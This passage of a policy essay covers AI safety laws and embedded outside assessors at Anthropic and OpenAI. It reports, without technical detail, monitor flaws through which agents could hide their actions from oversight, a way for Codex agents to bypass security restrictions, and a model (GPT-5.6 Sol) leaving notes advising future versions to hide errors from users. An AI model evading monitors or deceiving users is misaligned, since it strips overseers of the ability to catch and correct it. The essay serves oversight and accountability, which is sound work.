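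Illinois may narrow this last gap. Developers there will also have to send the state quarterly summaries of internal use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From 2028, an auditor could compare those summaries with a developer's own records and find a model the summaries left out.

### Backing for a refusal

Supporters of legal duties argue that such duties strengthen the position of employees who object to a launch on safety grounds. Without them, a safety officer can usually offer only a judgement about risk, and an executive can reply that he is willing to accept the risk. If the launch would breach a legal duty, she can also tell him that it would break the law. The company's lawyers, who often have more influence than she does, then have a reason to take her side.

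The argument is plausible, but it depends on how specific the duty is. The officer is in a strong position if the framework requires an evaluation before release and nobody has completed it, but in a weak one if it requires "appropriate" testing, because the executive can find someone to call the existing tests appropriate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute over its framework was about a single ambiguous line, which the company read in the way that allowed the launch.

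None of these laws gives the officer a veto, either. She still needs an executive to worry about the consequences, and a $1 million penalty may not be enough to worry one. By outside estimates, OpenAI spent several times that on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Fines under the AI Act could be far larger. A public investigation would probably worry an American developer more than the state penalties, because it could reveal who objected and who overruled them.

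A legal duty can give someone grounds to refuse a request without stopping colleagues from making it. Boeing's certifying engineers, for example, allegedly still faced pressure after Congress had banned it.

### Paperwork and weaker promises

Critics reply that companies will produce documents instead of improving safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

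More troubling, a legal duty to keep promises may discourage companies from making them. Suppose two developers both skip an outside test before a launch. The one that promised in its framework to commission such a test for every major model has broken the law, while the one that promised to use outside experts "where useful" probably has not. The company that made the firmer promise faces the greater legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer wording.

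There are already hints of this. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to hold back unsafe models in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, mainly competition, so the timing proves little. OpenAI's approach is more suggestive. It keeps its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, separate from its broader Preparedness Framework. If courts accept that division, OpenAI can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state can't easily enforce, though that may still be better than not making them.

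The EU Code is less exposed to this problem because it requires a signatory's framework to be at least "state of the art", with measurable risk levels and a safety margin. Companies still choose the levels, but they must justify them to the AI Office. The Illinois audits address the paperwork problem more than the weak promises, because an auditor will have little to report if a company has followed a vague framework.

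A state could fix much of this by requiring a few specific practices in every framework. For example, each developer might have to name an officer who can refuse a release and a director who hears any appeal. A company could then no longer lower its legal risk by leaving the officer out of its framework.

Paperwork is also more useful than its critics allow. The OCC could show what Wells Fargo's auditors had kept from their board because it had their plans, reports and emails. A developer that must describe its checks publicly and record its key decisions will leave similar evidence, and a manager about to overrule an objection will know that investigators may later read the record.

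## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to admit an outside auditor once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to host embedded assessors, which is potentially more intrusive. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic then hired a consulting firm that was already its business partner. OpenAI signed up four research organisations, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

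### What an assessor can learn on site

Outside testers usually examine a model before release by sending it prompts over the internet. They can find out what the model is able to do, but not whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved during internal use.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a flaw that testers without inside knowledge would almost certainly have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. By changing a single setting, the employee could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

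Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote assessors need credentials that a thief could steal, while on-site assessors can use the company's laptops in a locked room. On-site assessors also already know the systems and have a contract, so they can start investigating sooner if something goes wrong later.

Pre-release testers are still useful because they can test the version that customers will get, and several organisations can do so at once. They also see fewer trade secrets, so the developer has less reason to restrict what they publish.

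An internal auditor can return next month without negotiating a new contract, but she normally reports only to management and the board. An embedded assessor may be able to tell the public about findings the board ignored.

Developers have reason to worry that an embedded assessor could overhear a conversation about an unrelated project and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, like the one-year rule that stops some senior American bank examiners from taking paid work at banks they have supervised. They argue that strict enough rules could make an assessor less likely than an employee to take secrets to a competitor.

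The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that invites assessors in may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, which a competitor can avoid by refusing them. This disadvantage is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's pledge. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic also expects them to verify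 that a developer is keeping its safety commitments.

This role is broad and, as described, comes close to what Amodei promised. But Anthropic said that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. The Accenture deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a promise to name more evaluators within weeks.

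Accenture already had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and planned to train 30,000 people to help Accenture's clients use Claude. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in a year. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain this to the clients it was selling Claude to.

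### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines the published terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
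|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
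| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, and records of training, tests and monitoring | Not specified in the published summaries |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks on site, with selected models, test results and safety cases | Findings, except results about models that only staff use |

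Apollo has the most detailed brief. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. One reason to check these claims is that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

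METR can decide what to look for, but only within one training run. OpenAI concedes that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors, but they have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to share how it uses test results in release decisions. This information would be valuable because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

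Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than assessment, since its findings go mainly to the researchers who build the models. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

#### Who may talk to the assessors

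Interviews are one of the main advantages of being on site, but OpenAI limits them tightly. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who can be interviewed. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If she isn't on the approved list, OpenAI will find out that she came forward. If she is, Apollo can publish her account only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

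The rule on publication is defensible, because employees can be mistaken and Apollo shouldn't print rumours. The rule on unapproved employees is harder to justify, because an engineer may decide to say nothing after remembering that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers six weeks earlier. Two of the three say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside organisations.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

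Both points are fair, but Altman had promised employee-level access, and these terms fall short of it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### What a fuller assessment would cover

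Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether monitors cover the activity that matters and catch harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the alerts properly.
- **Security controls and permissions:** what the company stops its agents from doing, and whether they can get around those restrictions.
- **Model alignment:** whether models deceive people or cheat on tasks at any stage of their life, and whether current training methods will keep working on more capable models.

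OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on alignment. Apollo will examine part of the monitoring, and METR may examine more of it later. None of the pilots focuses mainly on permissions.

The paper asks for outside assessors to have the same access to systems, documents and people that a company gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Assessors could request anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, by contrast, limits access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

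Charnock and colleagues also want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A six-week review can't show whether a safeguard still works after the next model arrives or whether a promised fix has lasted.

#### How much confidence an audit can give

Even a long assessment may depend heavily on what the company tells the assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit in which the auditors take many of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

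They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's pilots seem closer to AAL-1 because they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. Labeling each assessment with its level would help readers, who might otherwise give a six-week review with selected documents the same weight as a year of unrestricted access.

#### Checking the company against its own policy

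As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A third-party compliance review would do exactly that. The reviewer would turn each promise in the safety policy into a question and look for evidence of the answer:

- Did staff run every required test, and on the version they released?
- Did the right people see the results before deciding?
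- Were the promised safeguards running on the day of release?
- Did the company investigate reports of noncompliance and finish the repairs?

The reviewer would also need a rule for ambiguous wording. With GPT-5.3-Codex, she could have reported that OpenAI complied under its own reading of the disputed table but might not have complied under the stricter one. Readers could then have judged OpenAI's reading.

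An assessor with embedded access could go further than Anthropic's yearly procedural review by comparing the paperwork with the systems in use. A company with a weak policy could still pass easily, so a compliance review needs the technical assessments alongside it.

### Can a company choose its own assessor?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disputes the assessors' independence. OpenAI decides how much access each assessor gets, and in many cases it also approves the team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. Anthropic picked Accenture and pays it. An assessor who causes trouble may not be invited back.

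One remedy is for assessors to take no money from the companies they assess. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though it has accepted free use of their models. This removes an obvious reason to be lenient, but METR still needs a company's permission to work inside it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR admitted that worry about future invitations can affect an assessor's wording.

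Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its personal connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the skills for this work and most of them know one another, so I doubt any qualified assessor could avoid such criticism entirely.

A ban on other business is easier to enforce. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. They said evaluators should not belong to or answer to AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

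Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Its fee doesn't break the condition on payment unless the amount depends on what it finds, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the contract after a critical report. Accenture can hire many people quickly and doesn't depend on Anthropic for most of its income. These advantages might justify using its staff for routine testing, but not relying on them as the main check on whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

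Assessors' right to publish helps only if the company can't edit their conclusions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of METR's Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, although METR approved the final text. Charnock and colleagues propose letting developers correct factual errors and remove sensitive details, while assessors keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

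*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided the waiting period has a fixed end.

The remedy I find most valuable, and one of the easiest to adopt, is letting assessors disclose what they couldn't check. Apollo Research negotiated this right with OpenAI and calls it "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can still keep its secrets, but it can't as easily present a partial review as proof that everything is safe.

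Even with all these remedies, a company could choose a friendlier assessor next year unless someone else makes the choice. Developers could pay into a shared fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, and an independent body or government agency could assign assessors for fixed terms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, so whoever assigns the assessors should also rotate the work among several of them.

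### Following one finding to the end

METR and Redwood have already completed one embedded review of OpenAI's monitoring, in a pilot separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI laptops that stayed on the premises.

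The assessors found the flaw mentioned earlier, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but haven't verified the fixes OpenAI says it made. They published a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it removed. So the public has only OpenAI's statement as evidence that an agent can no longer hide its actions in this way, and doesn't know who was responsible for the fix.

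Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee formally accountable for the response to a finding. That person would review the finding and oversee the fix. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted, its plan for carrying them out, and regular updates on its progress. The assessors would list anything unfinished in their next quarterly report.

If the employee did nothing, or if the concern was serious enough, the concern would go to the board or another oversight body. This could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, though the trust can't directly order a fix. An assessor at Anthropic may also be able to file a noncompliance report if the flaw breaks the safety policy, and the board would then hear about it.

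If the board also failed to act, the most serious concerns would go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues see this as a later step, once embedded assessments are better established. For now, an assessor could tell California's attorney general that a developer has broken its published framework. But SB 53 probably doesn't give her the protection it gives some employees, and a confidentiality agreement might deter her from speaking. Her contract should therefore state when she may go to the authorities and what information she may give them.

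Without such a clause, an assessor whose finding the company ignores can publish whatever her contract allows, refuse to come back, or keep asking. An internal audit function would help, because its staff would still be at the company after she left and could check the repair every few months. OpenAI could also settle the question about the monitoring flaw by inviting the two researchers back to retry the exploit and letting them publish the result.
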